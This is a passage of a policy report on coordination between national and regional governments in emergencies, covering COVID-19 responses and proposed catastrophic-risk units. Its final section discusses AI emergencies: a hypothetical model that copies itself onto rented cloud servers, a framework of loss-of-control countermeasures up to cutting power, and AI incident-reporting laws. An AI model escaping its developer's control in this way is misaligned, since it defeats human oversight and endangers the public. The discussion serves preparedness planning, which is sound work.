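The evidence is thin, though. It covers 23 measures in six countries, so the finding about decentralised countries probably rests on about 15 measures, and those from the same country are not independent. Germany also had more money to spend than Italy and a milder first wave. The experts who assessed each measure knew how it had turned out, and they may have remembered the coordination behind successful measures as better than it was.

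Spain provides a somewhat better test, because its regions and laws stayed the same. During the state of alarm, the national government adopted its first programme of business aid on its own. It later agreed with the regions how to divide the money for further programmes, and the researchers found that this helped to clarify needs. But by then everyone involved had also had months to learn, so coordination may explain only part of the improvement. The finding is plausible for economic aid but does not cover infection control.

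### National Cabinet and the conference of premiers

*Crisis management in federal states* (Schnabel, Freiburghaus and Hegele, 2022) describes councils as the main institutions through which federal states coordinated their responses. Australia created a new one, National Cabinet, which first met in March 2020. Its members are the Prime Minister and the state and territory leaders. It has no legal power over them, and each leader carries out its decisions under their own government's laws.

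Members of Australia's National Cabinet did not always wait for its decisions before acting. On 22 March 2020, hours before it was due to meet, the premiers of New South Wales and Victoria announced that they would shut non-essential businesses. National Cabinet agreed that evening on closures for the whole country. By acting on their own, the two states probably sped up the national decision.

Germany coordinated through an existing body, the conference of premiers, where the heads of the Länder governments meet. The Chancellor joined regularly during the pandemic. The conference's decisions are not legally binding. A federal law, the Infection Protection Act, gave the federal health minister additional powers but left the Länder to carry it out. According to *COVID-19 and Territorial Policy Dynamics in Western Europe*, the federal government chose to coordinate and mediate among the 16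 Länder instead of bypassing them.

Regional freedom helped at first. Other Länder adopted Bavaria's early restrictions and Berlin's system of warning indicators. But the conference worked less well as the pandemic went on. In mid-October 2020, with infections rising, the leaders could agree only on fairly mild measures, and two weeks later they agreed to close restaurants and leisure facilities. In March 2021 they agreed on an "emergency brake" that would bring back restrictions wherever infections passed a set level, but several Länder applied it loosely or not at all. Later that month, after meeting all night, they agreed on extra days of rest at Easter. Chancellor Angela Merkel withdrew the plan the next day and apologised.

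In April Germany's federal parliament wrote the emergency brake into law, so that it applied automatically. Parliament could do this because the constitution lets it legislate on infectious diseases, but not on peacetime disaster control.

Both councils agreed most easily in March 2020, when all their members feared the same thing. This fits Schnabel and Hegele's finding about high pressure. Once some regions had many infections and others few, each leader had a good local reason to want something different.

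### Closed borders and competition for supplies

Australian states closed their borders to one another even though they belonged to National Cabinet. Tasmania began requiring most arrivals to quarantine in March 2020. In July New South Wales closed its border with Victoria for the first time since the influenza pandemic of 1919. Western Australia kept some form of border restriction for almost two years.

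Australia's federal government opposed some state border closures and for a time supported a businessman's legal challenge to Western Australia's. The High Court upheld the state's border rules in November 2020. Although the constitution guarantees free movement between the states, the court accepted that a state could restrict it to protect health.

Not all of this was failed coordination. Western Australia had only about ten deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, among more than 2.5 million people. Its remoteness helped, but a judge who examined the evidence found that the border rules had substantially reduced the risk of importing the virus. If the national government had forced every state to keep its border open, more people in Western Australia would probably have died.

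The closures also had harmful spillovers. The border between New South Wales and Victoria runs between Albury and Wodonga, two cities that share a hospital service. When it closed, staff and patients needed permits to cross. Governments could have agreed in advance on how to treat border towns, medical transfers and freight, even if they disagreed about whether to close the border.

Competition between governments for supplies is harder to defend. The Bertelsmann Foundation's *Federalism in Crisis* describes repeated disputes in the United States between national, state and local leaders over buying medical supplies, while relations in Germany stayed largely cooperative. In March 2020 President Trump told governors to try to get ventilators and other equipment themselves. Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York complained that states were bidding against one another and against FEMA, as if on eBay.

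When factories are already running at full capacity, competing bids raise the price of masks without producing any more that week. The masks go to whoever pays most or moves fastest, which may not be the place with the most patients. High prices eventually attract new suppliers, but this takes months. A single national buyer could have paid less and sent supplies where infections were rising, provided the states trusted it to share them fairly.

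Regions can also solve part of this problem without a national body. In April 2020 Alberta, which had bought early, sent ventilators, masks and gloves to other Canadian provinces. In May seven north-eastern US states agreed to buy equipment together. However, both steps came after the first scramble for supplies, and Alberta had more than it expected to need. Neither case is strong evidence of what happens when every region is short at once.

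### The four governments of the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom had no equivalent of National Cabinet. From January to June 2020, the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments coordinated through COBR, the UK government's emergency committee, and through ministerial groups on particular subjects, according to Guderjan and colleagues' review. They produced a joint action plan, a single Coronavirus Act and a common lockdown. After that, they set different rules and issued competing public messages.

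Kleider and Toubeau class the United Kingdom as a case of non-coordination for the whole of 2020, even though the devolved governments chose to act in the same way as the UK government that spring. The study's scores measure who had the authority to decide, and the devolved governments always had authority over their own health measures.

The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry found in a November 2025 report that all four governments had underestimated the threat in early 2020, and that the devolved governments had relied too much on the UK government to lead. All four went into lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry cited modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The figure is uncertain because it depends on how people would have behaved, but it is hard to dispute that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths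 in that wave.

By the usual standards, the UK's four governments coordinated best in March 2020. They shared their scientific advice and acted on the same day, but they all acted late. Close coordination makes regions less likely to undermine each other's efforts, but more likely to all make the same mistake. If Scotland had locked down a week earlier, it would have saved lives there and might have pushed the others to follow, as New South Wales and Victoria did with Australia's other governments.

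Relations worsened in May, when the UK government replaced the message "stay at home" with "stay alert". Scotland's First Minister, Nicola Sturgeon, said she had learned of the new slogan from the Sunday newspapers. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept "stay at home". Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, later told the inquiry that it would have been "optically wrong" for him to hold regular meetings with the first ministers, because this would have made the United Kingdom look like a federation. He left most of these meetings to a colleague. The inquiry concluded that a lack of trust between Johnson and the first ministers affected how they made decisions.

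Different policies were not always a mistake. In autumn 2020 Scotland imposed strict local measures, and the inquiry found that cases there grew more slowly, which avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. Wales introduced a two-week "firebreak", which the inquiry thought came too late, and it had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four UK nations between August and December. The comparison is useful because the four nations have similar health systems and shared much of their scientific advice, but it covers only four places, which differed in housing, work and earlier infection.

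Money also limited what the devolved governments could do. Wales had the power to close its businesses for a "firebreak" lockdown in October 2020 but could not afford to pay their workers for long. It asked the UK Treasury to bring forward a more generous wage subsidy, and the Treasury said the tax authority could not do this in time. About a week later, the UK government announced a lockdown in England and extended its existing wage subsidy for the whole country. A region has a strong reason to delay restrictions if it does not know whether the national government will support its workers.

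The inquiry recommended new structures for communication between the four governments in an emergency, so that they could align their policies where sensible and explain any remaining differences. This modest, realistic proposal would have prevented the dispute over the slogan, but probably not the late lockdown.

### Did centralised countries have fewer deaths?

The OECD found that its members chose centralised approaches to the pandemic twice as often as decentralised ones, and that either approach could contain the virus if levels of government coordinated well. The second finding is hard to test because observers tend to judge coordination partly by how well the virus was contained.

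*Policy performance in crisis* (Shafi and Mallinson, 2025) reaches a much stronger conclusion. It compares 80 countries using cases and deaths in 2020 and an index of how much authority their regions have. The model also included population density, the share of people aged 65 and over, the number of political parties, and how abruptly policy changed. Each additional point on the index was associated with about 15 percent more deaths (a coefficient of 0.138 on the logarithm of deaths, with a standard error of 0.021). In a simple comparison, federal countries had about seven times as many deaths as unitary ones.

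Shafi and Mallinson's death rates are almost certainly misleading. They report 351 deaths per thousand people for the United States, 195 for Brazil and 149 for India, but a rate of 351 per thousand would mean that more than a third of Americans died. The figures match each country's total deaths in thousands. By official counts, the rates were roughly 1.1 per thousand in the United States, 0.9 in Brazil and 0.1 in India.

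If the model uses totals, it mostly compares large countries with small ones. Suppose a federation of 100 million people and a unitary state of 5 million both lose one person in a thousand. The federation has 100,000 deaths and the unitary state 5,000, so federalism appears 20 times as deadly even though each person faced the same risk. The model does not control for population size, and many of the world's largest countries are federal. Shafi and Mallinson checked that their results held without autocracies and without the three largest totals, but neither check removes this problem.

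By contrast, *Institutions and the uneven geography of the first wave* found that regions with more autonomy had fewer excess deaths during the first wave than those under more centralised systems, other things being equal. It also found some odd results, such as more deaths in regions with better governments, which its authors suspect may arise because the explanatory factors overlap too much to separate their effects. Early in the pandemic, a region's deaths also depended heavily on whether infected travellers happened to arrive there in February.

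Neither study gives a government a good reason to centralise or decentralise its health system before the next pandemic. The division of powers between levels of government largely determined who could close a school or a border, whether a national government needed regional officials to deliver its aid, and how easily a country could hand powers back once infections fell. It explains much less about whether leaders acted in time. Germany and the United States responded differently although both are federations with strong regions, and the United Kingdom locked down late even though all four of its governments agreed.

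A central unit could have helped national and regional governments settle narrow questions before 2020, such as who buys masks in a shortage, how patients cross a closed border, and who pays workers when one region shuts down before the rest. Australia's National Coordination Mechanism handled some of these problems during the pandemic, but its members had to work out most of the answers after the virus arrived. A central unit could not have made Johnson trust the first ministers or persuaded American governors to share the President's view of the virus.

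## Which kinds of national unit have been built or proposed?

COVID-19 prompted several governments to create or consider new national units for large emergencies, and floods, fires and the war in Ukraine added to the pressure. Most of these units are assessors, coordinators or operators. A fourth type, the overseer, checks whether other bodies have prepared for catastrophic risks and presses them to do better. Many units do more than one of these jobs, so the labels refer to each unit's main task.

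### Assessor: the US law on global catastrophic risk

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act covers events that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, including those that could cause human extinction. It relies on existing agencies rather than creating a new one. According to PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management*, an online guide to the statute, the Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment with other federal bodies, including the State Department, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. The assessment had to cover severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and accidental or deliberate harm from emerging technologies.

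The first report was due within a year, and further ones follow every ten years. Each must explain the risks in both technical and plain language, state the limits of the assessment, and propose improvements for the next one. It must also estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, which makes rare events look much less remote. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. Over a four-year presidential term it is only about 4 percent, which helps explain why a president might leave the problem to a successor.

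The Act also requires a new annex to federal emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The strategy must cover coordination with state, local and tribal governments. Planners must assume that the catastrophe has left those governments largely unable to function, and that the armed forces may be too busy elsewhere to help much. These assumptions are close to Quarantelli's criteria for a catastrophe, and they rule out a plan that depends on a governor's request.

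RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. RAND found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, largely because of pandemics, nuclear conflict, climate change and artificial intelligence, which all depend on human activity. The estimates for volcanic eruptions and impacts from space are more solid than the estimate for nuclear war, because geologists and astronomers can count past events, while there is no record of nuclear wars between great powers from which to calculate a rate.

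The assessment seems to have had little effect so far. PolicyRisk wrote in May 2026 that the government had published little under the Act, and that the Trump administration had shifted its attention to terrorism, immigration and drugs. This is weak evidence, because the entry overlooks the RAND assessment and names no source for the change in priorities. But FEMA, which shares responsibility for the work, has been losing staff, and the law sets no penalty for ignoring the findings. The next full report is not due until the 2030s, which is a long wait for an updated assessment of engineered viruses or AI.

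The United Kingdom revises its assessment far more often. Its National Security Risk Assessment is confidential, but a public version is published as the National Risk Register. Under what the UK Government calls a "dynamic" model, departments can now update individual risks as circumstances change. Outside experts challenge the assumptions. This should help the government spot new dangers sooner, but its forecasts can still be wrong. The 2017 register, for example, suggested that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in the country.

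### Overseer: the British chief risk officer

Much of the British debate has been about who should make departments act on such assessments. In 2021 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, borrowed an answer from banking. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, set out three layers:

1. **Units inside departments.** Eight small teams, each with two to six civil servants, would manage extreme risks day to day. Five would cover AI, biological threats, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, and the electricity grid. The other three would handle research, the government's own risk management, and international work.
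2. **A central office under a chief risk officer.** The officer could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response. The office would check departments' plans, train officials and regularly test where the country was vulnerable.
3. **An independent institute.** Its 13 staff would include technical experts and former civil servants. They would audit the system from outside government and send recommendations to the chief risk officer.

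Risk officers in banks often report both to the chief executive and to the chair of an independent risk committee, which makes it harder for either to silence them. Ord likewise wanted the chief risk officer to report both to the head of the civil service and to a committee chaired by the head of the institute.

The plan would cost £8.26 million a year, with £4.12 million for the three layers and £4.14 million for the chief risk officer to start on improvements. Ord justified it partly by his personal estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, most of it from AI and engineered pandemics. Many people reject that estimate, but the spending can be justified without it. If a catastrophe like COVID-19 would cost the country £300 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is £3 billion a year, and the plan would pay for itself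 by reducing that loss by about 0.3 percent.

This makes the proposal look cheap, perhaps misleadingly. A team of four officials can find out that the grid lacks spare transformers, but £4.14 million will not buy many. Fixing such gaps will cost more than identifying them, and the plan is only worth having if somebody funds that work.

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee took up the idea later that year after hearing 85 witnesses. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any department and headed by a chief risk officer. The office would set standards, audit the country's preparedness, and keep a digital library of lessons from past emergencies and exercises. Local responders, the devolved governments and central government would all have access to the library.

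The committee thought the existing system discouraged challenge. Much of the national risk assessment was secret, and some of the scientists meant to review it lacked the clearance to read all of it. The committee, which had seen one of the restricted versions, thought much of it could safely be made public. Ministers had also been paying less attention. The National Security Council's subcommittee on hazards and emergency planning was suspended in July 2019, about six months before the pandemic.

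Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the committee that a minister for resilience would not solve the problem, because the Treasury would starve that minister of funds for the same reasons it already neglected unlikely disasters. The committee agreed that neither a new minister nor a new agency would fix the incentives. It wanted the government to set a target for spending on resilience, based on the capabilities the independent office said the country needed.

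The committee also blamed the Treasury's use of discounting, which gives a benefit less value the later it arrives. At the annual rate of 3.5 percent that the Treasury then used, £100 of benefit in 30 years is worth about £36 today. Discounting therefore weakens the case for a sea wall that will matter mainly in 2080. It explains the neglect of pandemics less well, since a pandemic could start next year. At the same rate, a measure that reduces expected losses by £10 million every year, starting now, is worth nearly £290 million. The Treasury would often approve such a measure if it applied its own formula, so the main problem is probably the one Letwin described.

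### The civil service's objections

Two of the UK's most senior officials argued against the proposed chief risk officer when a House of Commons committee questioned them about risk in January 2022, Civil Service World reported. Alex Chisholm, who ran the Cabinet Office, said that a bank's risks are mostly financial, while the National Risk Register covered about 130 kinds, and that no one person could be an authority on all of them. Sir Chris Wormald, who ran the health department, doubted that anyone was capable of the job. The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, suspected "real institutional resistance" and noted that the government already had a chief medical officer and a chief scientific officer.

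Her comparison answers much of the objection about expertise. A chief scientific adviser is not an expert in every science either, but does the job by knowing whom to ask and recognising a poor answer. Ord's version also keeps the specialists in the departments.

Chisholm's second objection, which is harder to dismiss, was that officials would stop worrying about risks once somebody else had "risk" in their title. A permanent secretary (the civil servant who runs a department) might treat the chief risk officer's approval of a plan as proof that it was good enough, even though the department knew the plan's weaknesses better. This is a danger with any auditor. However, giving each risk to one department had already left gaps in responsibility. Nobody in the education department, for example, had felt responsible for a plan to close every school. The government later concluded that it had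 treated a pandemic as a health emergency and done little planning outside the health sector (Markson, 2022, *Government to create new head of resilience role*).

In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Government, March 2022), ministers agreed "with the principle" of stronger accountability, but put off a decision on the office and the chief risk officer until the COVID-19 inquiry and a review of crisis capabilities had finished. They had already replaced the suspended ministerial subcommittee with a new one. They also repeated Chisholm's worry that a new structure might weaken the accountability of the people closest to the risk.

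That December the government instead announced a head of resilience, who would guide departments and encourage them to follow common standards. Departments would keep responsibility for their own risks. The post is inside the Cabinet Office, so its holder reports to the people whose preparation most needs checking. The government also promised an annual statement to Parliament on its performance, which at least gives members a regular chance to question it.

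### What the devolved governments wanted

The 2021 committee also heard from officials of the devolved governments, whose main complaint was that central government told them too little. Shirley Rogers of the Scottish Government said central government tended to treat it "as if we are a department" and to consult it only on what people in London thought it needed to know. Reg Kilpatrick of the Welsh Government said his ministers were sometimes frustrated at being invited into meetings as guests rather than as a partner government.

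Wales had little part in preparing the 2019 risk assessment, although both it and Scotland used the assessment to write their own. Kilpatrick explained that the Welsh Government held many of the powers needed to respond to a crisis and could not prepare properly without knowing the scale and details of the risks. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee judged the UK government's engagement "superficial and ad-hoc". It recommended an agreed set of contacts and meetings, from officials up to ministers, with rules on when the UK government must consult.

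The testimony of these witnesses is good evidence that regional governments can want a central assessor. The witnesses wanted earlier access and more detail, and had no objection to the UK government studying risks that they would have to manage. They might not have welcomed an outside body that graded their hospitals' plans.

### The inquiry's independent body

The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry proposed a national preparedness body in its first report, in July 2024. In a statement on the inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, its chair, Baroness Hallett, called the body the last and most important of her recommendations. Parliament would create it by statute, and it would assess preparedness for emergencies affecting the whole system of government across the United Kingdom. It would advise all four governments, recommend what capacity they needed, and consult charities and local directors of public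 health about protecting vulnerable people. Hallett wanted a temporary version running within 12 months, before the law was ready.

The body would have no power to give orders or spend money on preparations. It would influence ministers by publishing judgements that they found hard to ignore. A statute would ensure that only Parliament could abolish it, which would protect it from a prime minister who lost patience with it.

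The UK already has a similar body for one long-term risk. The Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008, advises the UK government and the three devolved governments and reports publicly on their progress. It shows that one expert body can serve all four governments. Its record is also a warning, because successive governments have been slow to improve the country's preparations for a warmer climate despite the committee's repeated criticism.

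Ministers did not commit to the inquiry's proposal when they responded in January 2025. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that they accepted that independent advice was essential, but stressed that the government would always remain accountable for policy and for how it used its resources. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a body that only advises.

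In December 2025 the UK government ran a pilot in which experts from outside government reviewed preparedness and wrote a report with recommendations. The Scottish Government took part. A month later, the four governments were still consulting one another about the permanent body, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). Hallett had wanted a temporary body in place well before then. The consultation matters because the Westminster Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the devolved legislatures. Giving an inspector access to Scottish hospitals' plans would therefore require political agreement in Edinburgh as well as a law passed in London.

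The UK government has strengthened the centre in smaller ways. By summer 2025 the Cabinet Office was co-chairing the boards for several catastrophic risks with the departments that lead on them. It had also written an operating plan for each catastrophic risk, with "indicative thresholds" for when it would take charge of the response. For example, in a national power cut the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, other departments would deal with the effects on hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the decisions. The government has also planned a large national exercise with the devolved governments every year from 2026 to 2030.

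The devolved governments are now better informed than in 2021. Their officials can use a tool that estimates how many vulnerable people an emergency would affect. UK Government (2026), replying to the inquiry's second report, said it had worked with the devolved governments on the operating plans, and that their chief scientific advisers would be able to observe meetings of the emergency science group from the start of a crisis. But all four governments have rejected the inquiry's idea of a single UK-wide strategy because they thought it would be unwieldy and conflict with devolution.

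The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), published on 16 November, called the country "seriously underprepared" and its leadership fragmented. The new committee wants a Cabinet minister whose only job is resilience, and a Chief Resilience Officer with the rank of permanent secretary. Its full report, *Are we ready?*, says that dozens of committees, strategies and action plans already exist, but that most of them are not connected. It also found that the last British factory making antibiotics closed in 2025.

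The 2021 committee doubted that a minister would help. The newer committee may be right that somebody in the Cabinet has to argue for resilience every week, which no auditor can do. But a minister without a large budget is easy to outvote, and Letwin's prediction still applies. A minister and an independent body also solve different problems, so a government could have both. The minister can push a decision through, and the independent body can say in public that the decision was inadequate.

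Ten days after that report, the Cabinet Office published its *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), a 79-page baseline for what departments should do about the risks they own. The government had promised in 2022 to clarify these roles by 2025. A future overseer could measure departments against the document, but for now the Cabinet Office and the departments do this themselves. Britain has not tried an independent overseer for catastrophic risks beyond the pilot, so nobody knows how well one would work.

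### Coordinators: Australia's agency and Germany's joint centre

Australia's federal government created its National Emergency Management Agency in September 2022 by merging a recovery agency with the office that had handled federal disaster help. The agency runs the National Coordination Mechanism, watches for emergencies around the clock, and arranges federal help when a state asks for it.

The agency's strongest tool is the federal Disaster Ready Fund, which offers up to A$200 million a year for mitigation over five years and usually pays no more than half of a project's cost. The funding secures cooperation without any new powers, although the first round did nothing to address catastrophic risks. The agency also has a small operational role, keeping a modest stockpile of shelters, generators and water treatment equipment that states can request.

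The best evidence that the agency is useful is the COVID-19 inquiry's praise for its coordination mechanism, although that mechanism is older than the agency. The agency's staff work on floods and fires every summer, so they know their counterparts in the states. FEMA could lose this advantage if it withdrew from ordinary disasters. But when several cyclones arrive in one month, this routine work can leave officials no time to plan for rare events such as a volcanic winter.

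Germany's joint competence centre, the *Gemeinsames Kompetenzzentrum Bevölkerungsschutz* (GeKoB), is weaker because the constitution limits joint decisions. It opened at the federal civil protection office in June 2022. Federal and Land staff work there on joint assessments, but a Land could ignore any recommendation it disliked.

In May 2026 the federal interior ministry presented a pact for civil protection. Bundesministerium des Innern's *Eckpunkte Pakt für den Bevölkerungsschutz* (2026) promises to develop a common digital picture of emergencies inside Germany, updated in real time, so that everyone responsible works from the same information. Its stated aim is to overcome obstacles created by dividing responsibilities between levels of government and between ministries. Four years after the joint centre opened, the federal government and the Länder still had to build this shared picture,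 which is a basic tool for a coordinator. The reason may be incompatible computer systems as much as unwilling Länder.

The pact brings much more money than the joint centre had. The ministry plans to invest €10 billion by 2029, about €120 per resident. It is also creating a steering staff, the Civil Defence Command, to align civil plans with the armed forces' plan for defending Germany. Because civil defence is a federal task, this staff can do more in its field than the joint centre can. The ministry also promises a draft law with clear guidelines for federal, Land and local authorities in crises short of war, though an ordinary law cannot remove the constitutional limits.

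The municipalities have reason to be less pleased, because the pact gives them "a central role", in peacetime too, but does not specify a sum for the staff who would have to extend their disaster plans. It offers them a practical guide with realistic scenarios for this work. A large city can probably spare someone, but in a small rural district the same few people may already be responsible for fire protection, floods and evacuation. It would be hard for the federal government to correct this, because the Länder are responsible for funding their municipalities.

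### Operators: German equipment and Japan's new agency

Most of the German pact's named purchases strengthen the federation as an operator. About €3 billion will go on buildings for the THW, the federal relief agency, with at least a hundred new ones by 2030. The THW's logistics centres will hold heavy tractors and vehicles for moving drinking water, food and fuel. By 2029 the federation also wants:

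- well over 1,000 new special vehicles for the THW and the Länder, some for carrying badly injured people and others for detecting chemical, biological and radioactive dangers;
- medical units with their own doctors at 61 sites, able to treat large numbers of casualties before they reach a hospital;
- €150 million of investment in water supply, including emergency wells;
- the first stage of a national reserve of emergency generators.

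The ministry's main reason for these measures is Russia's war against Ukraine, though much of the equipment would be just as useful in peacetime. The vehicles that the federal office provides to the Länder fit particularly easily with regional powers, because the federation buys them and local crews drive them, so nobody has to decide who commands whom. But a Land may be reluctant to send its vehicles elsewhere if it fears needing them itself, and the federation can direct only the equipment it has kept.

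The Bundesministerium des Innern's list also reflects the threat that justified it. It includes many protective suits and decontamination vehicles, which would be useful in an attack. A pandemic would require far more masks and ventilators, and a global crop failure would require food stocks that could last many months.

In December 2025 Japan's cabinet decided to set up a Disaster Management Agency during 2026, headed by the Prime Minister, with a dedicated minister and roughly 350 staff. It would take over the work of a smaller bureau in the Cabinet Office. The agency could formally recommend that other ministries change their plans, and its regional offices would prepare for the great earthquakes that scientists expect along the Pacific coast.

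The planned agency would be only partly an operator, although supporters often compare it with FEMA. The troops, police officers and firefighters who do most of the rescue work in Japan would stay in their own organisations. With such a small staff, the agency would mainly plan for earthquakes and direct other national bodies when one strikes.

The Japanese unit's relationship with the prefectures, the country's regions, builds on an existing division of work. Mayors order evacuations and run shelters. Prefectural governors support the municipalities and can ask for troops. The national government provides money and supplies, sometimes without waiting for a request, as after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes. Since 2024 the law has also let the cabinet give instructions to local authorities in a grave emergency that no specific law covers. Because Japan is a decentralised state rather than a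 federation, an ordinary law was enough to make this change. Many local leaders objected that officials in Tokyo might give orders without understanding local conditions.

### How much regional consent does each type need?

The four types depend on regions to different degrees, and a region that refuses to help does different damage to each.

| Type | What it can do without the regions | What it needs from them | If a region refuses |
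|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor, such as the one under the US Act | Study any hazard with national data and its own experts | Honest figures on stocks, staff and plans | It can describe the hazard but not how well that region would cope |
| Overseer, such as the UK inquiry's proposed body | Audit national departments | Access to regional plans, by agreement or by law | It can report the refusal, and little else |
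| Coordinator, such as Australia's agency | Bring national departments and companies together | Officials who can commit their governments, and follow-through afterwards | The joint plan has a gap, which neighbouring regions may have to fill |
| Operator, such as Germany's THW | Train crews and hold supplies | A request, or a law that allows uninvited help | Crews wait at the border, or arrive and argue about who is in charge |

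An assessor needs the least consent from regions. Regions also seem to accept operators fairly readily, even though operators send people into their territory. By the time crews set out, the region can see the flood or power cut, and it gives up little by accepting outside help. Eight Spanish regions even asked the national government to take command during the blackout.

A coordinator probably has the harder task. Even in years without a crisis, it must repeatedly get busy officials to agree to plans that may mostly benefit other places. It also needs governments to keep their promises, which Australian states did not always do during the pandemic.

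For an overseer, the answer depends on whom it inspects. The office that the 2021 Lords committee proposed could have started with national departments, whose agreement the Prime Minister could require. Extending the audit to regional hospitals and fire services would cover the bodies that would do most of the work in a catastrophe, but it would also involve governments that may see a bad grade as a political attack. The December 2025 pilot suggests asking governments to volunteer for review, since those that do will find it harder to dismiss the result.

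## Who would manage an AI emergency in a federal country?

In a flood or a fire, local officials see the damage first and national experts arrive later. In an emergency caused by artificial intelligence, national experts could be the first to know. The source might be a single AI model running in one company's data centres, understood only by the company's engineers and a few national specialists. Regional and local services would have to deal with the consequences, such as power cuts, frozen payments or hospitals without patient records, and their staff might not know for days that AI was involved.

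*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself out of its developer's systems onto rented cloud servers. A government would need to know who would detect this, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it could use to make the cloud companies cut the model off. A state emergency office does not normally do any of this, but it would have a large role if the model then disrupted a hospital.

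Stopping the model could cause a second emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It sorts countermeasures into three classes by severity. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next include shutting down parts of the communications network and denying the AI computing power. The most drastic include cutting off electricity, despite catastrophic side effects, to prevent something even worse. A national official who used measures from either of the two more severe classes would deliberately cause the kind of outage that regional services have to manage.

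Regional preparation could therefore give the national government more options. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. A state could help by buying backup generators for its hospitals, which requires no expertise in AI. His framework is theoretical, since no government has had to contain an AI system on this scale.

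### Incident reports to California and New York

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the first legal duties to report AI emergencies come from two state laws, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both require large developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare the two laws in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* and find their text nearly identical, though New York's is stricter in places.

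| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; 15 days for other critical incidents | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, whichever public safety authority suits the incident | The state, which is placing its oversight of developers in the Department of Financial Services |
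| Highest penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

The choice of which agency receives incident reports matters because agencies are equipped for different emergencies. TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) names California's Office of Emergency Services as the channel for severe incidents. That office also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes, so it already has contacts at hospitals and water companies. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, so it would be well placed to respond if an AI system disrupted payments, but it would have to bring in the state's emergency managers for almost anything else.

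Neither law gives the recipient of a report much power over the model. California's office can pass a report to the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, and it can warn the services likely to be affected. SB 53 does not let it order a developer to switch off a model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that failed to report, but only afterwards. The governor has broad powers in a state emergency, but they apply only within California, and the model may be running on servers in another state, such as Virginia.

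Mengesha and colleagues object that reporting laws are written on the assumption that whoever receives a report can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. They add that a government with only some of these capabilities may in effect have none. That is probably right about stopping a runaway model but too pessimistic about managing the consequences, because an office that cannot contain an incident can still tell hospitals to print their medication lists before the network fails.

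The deadlines would also work better for some incidents than others. If a developer finds that its model has helped someone towards a biological weapon, a report may still be useful days or weeks later. But some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, as Gruetzemacher points out, and a report 24 hours later would mostly explain an outage that people already knew about. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers allows even longer, two days, to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

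These state laws have an unusual spillover, because many of the leading developers are based in California and the office it pays for receives warnings that matter to the whole country. A hospital in Ohio might depend on a report sent to California, but SB 53 does not require California to warn Ohio. A national body that received every report and passed it to all the states would clearly be better, and California would lose nothing.

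### The federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

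| Bill | What a developer would face | Who would do the testing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A licensing system, with approval required before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft from three House members) | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties | Government evaluators inside the companies |

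Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to an emergency law. It would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt in an emergency almost as soon as it passed, though most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

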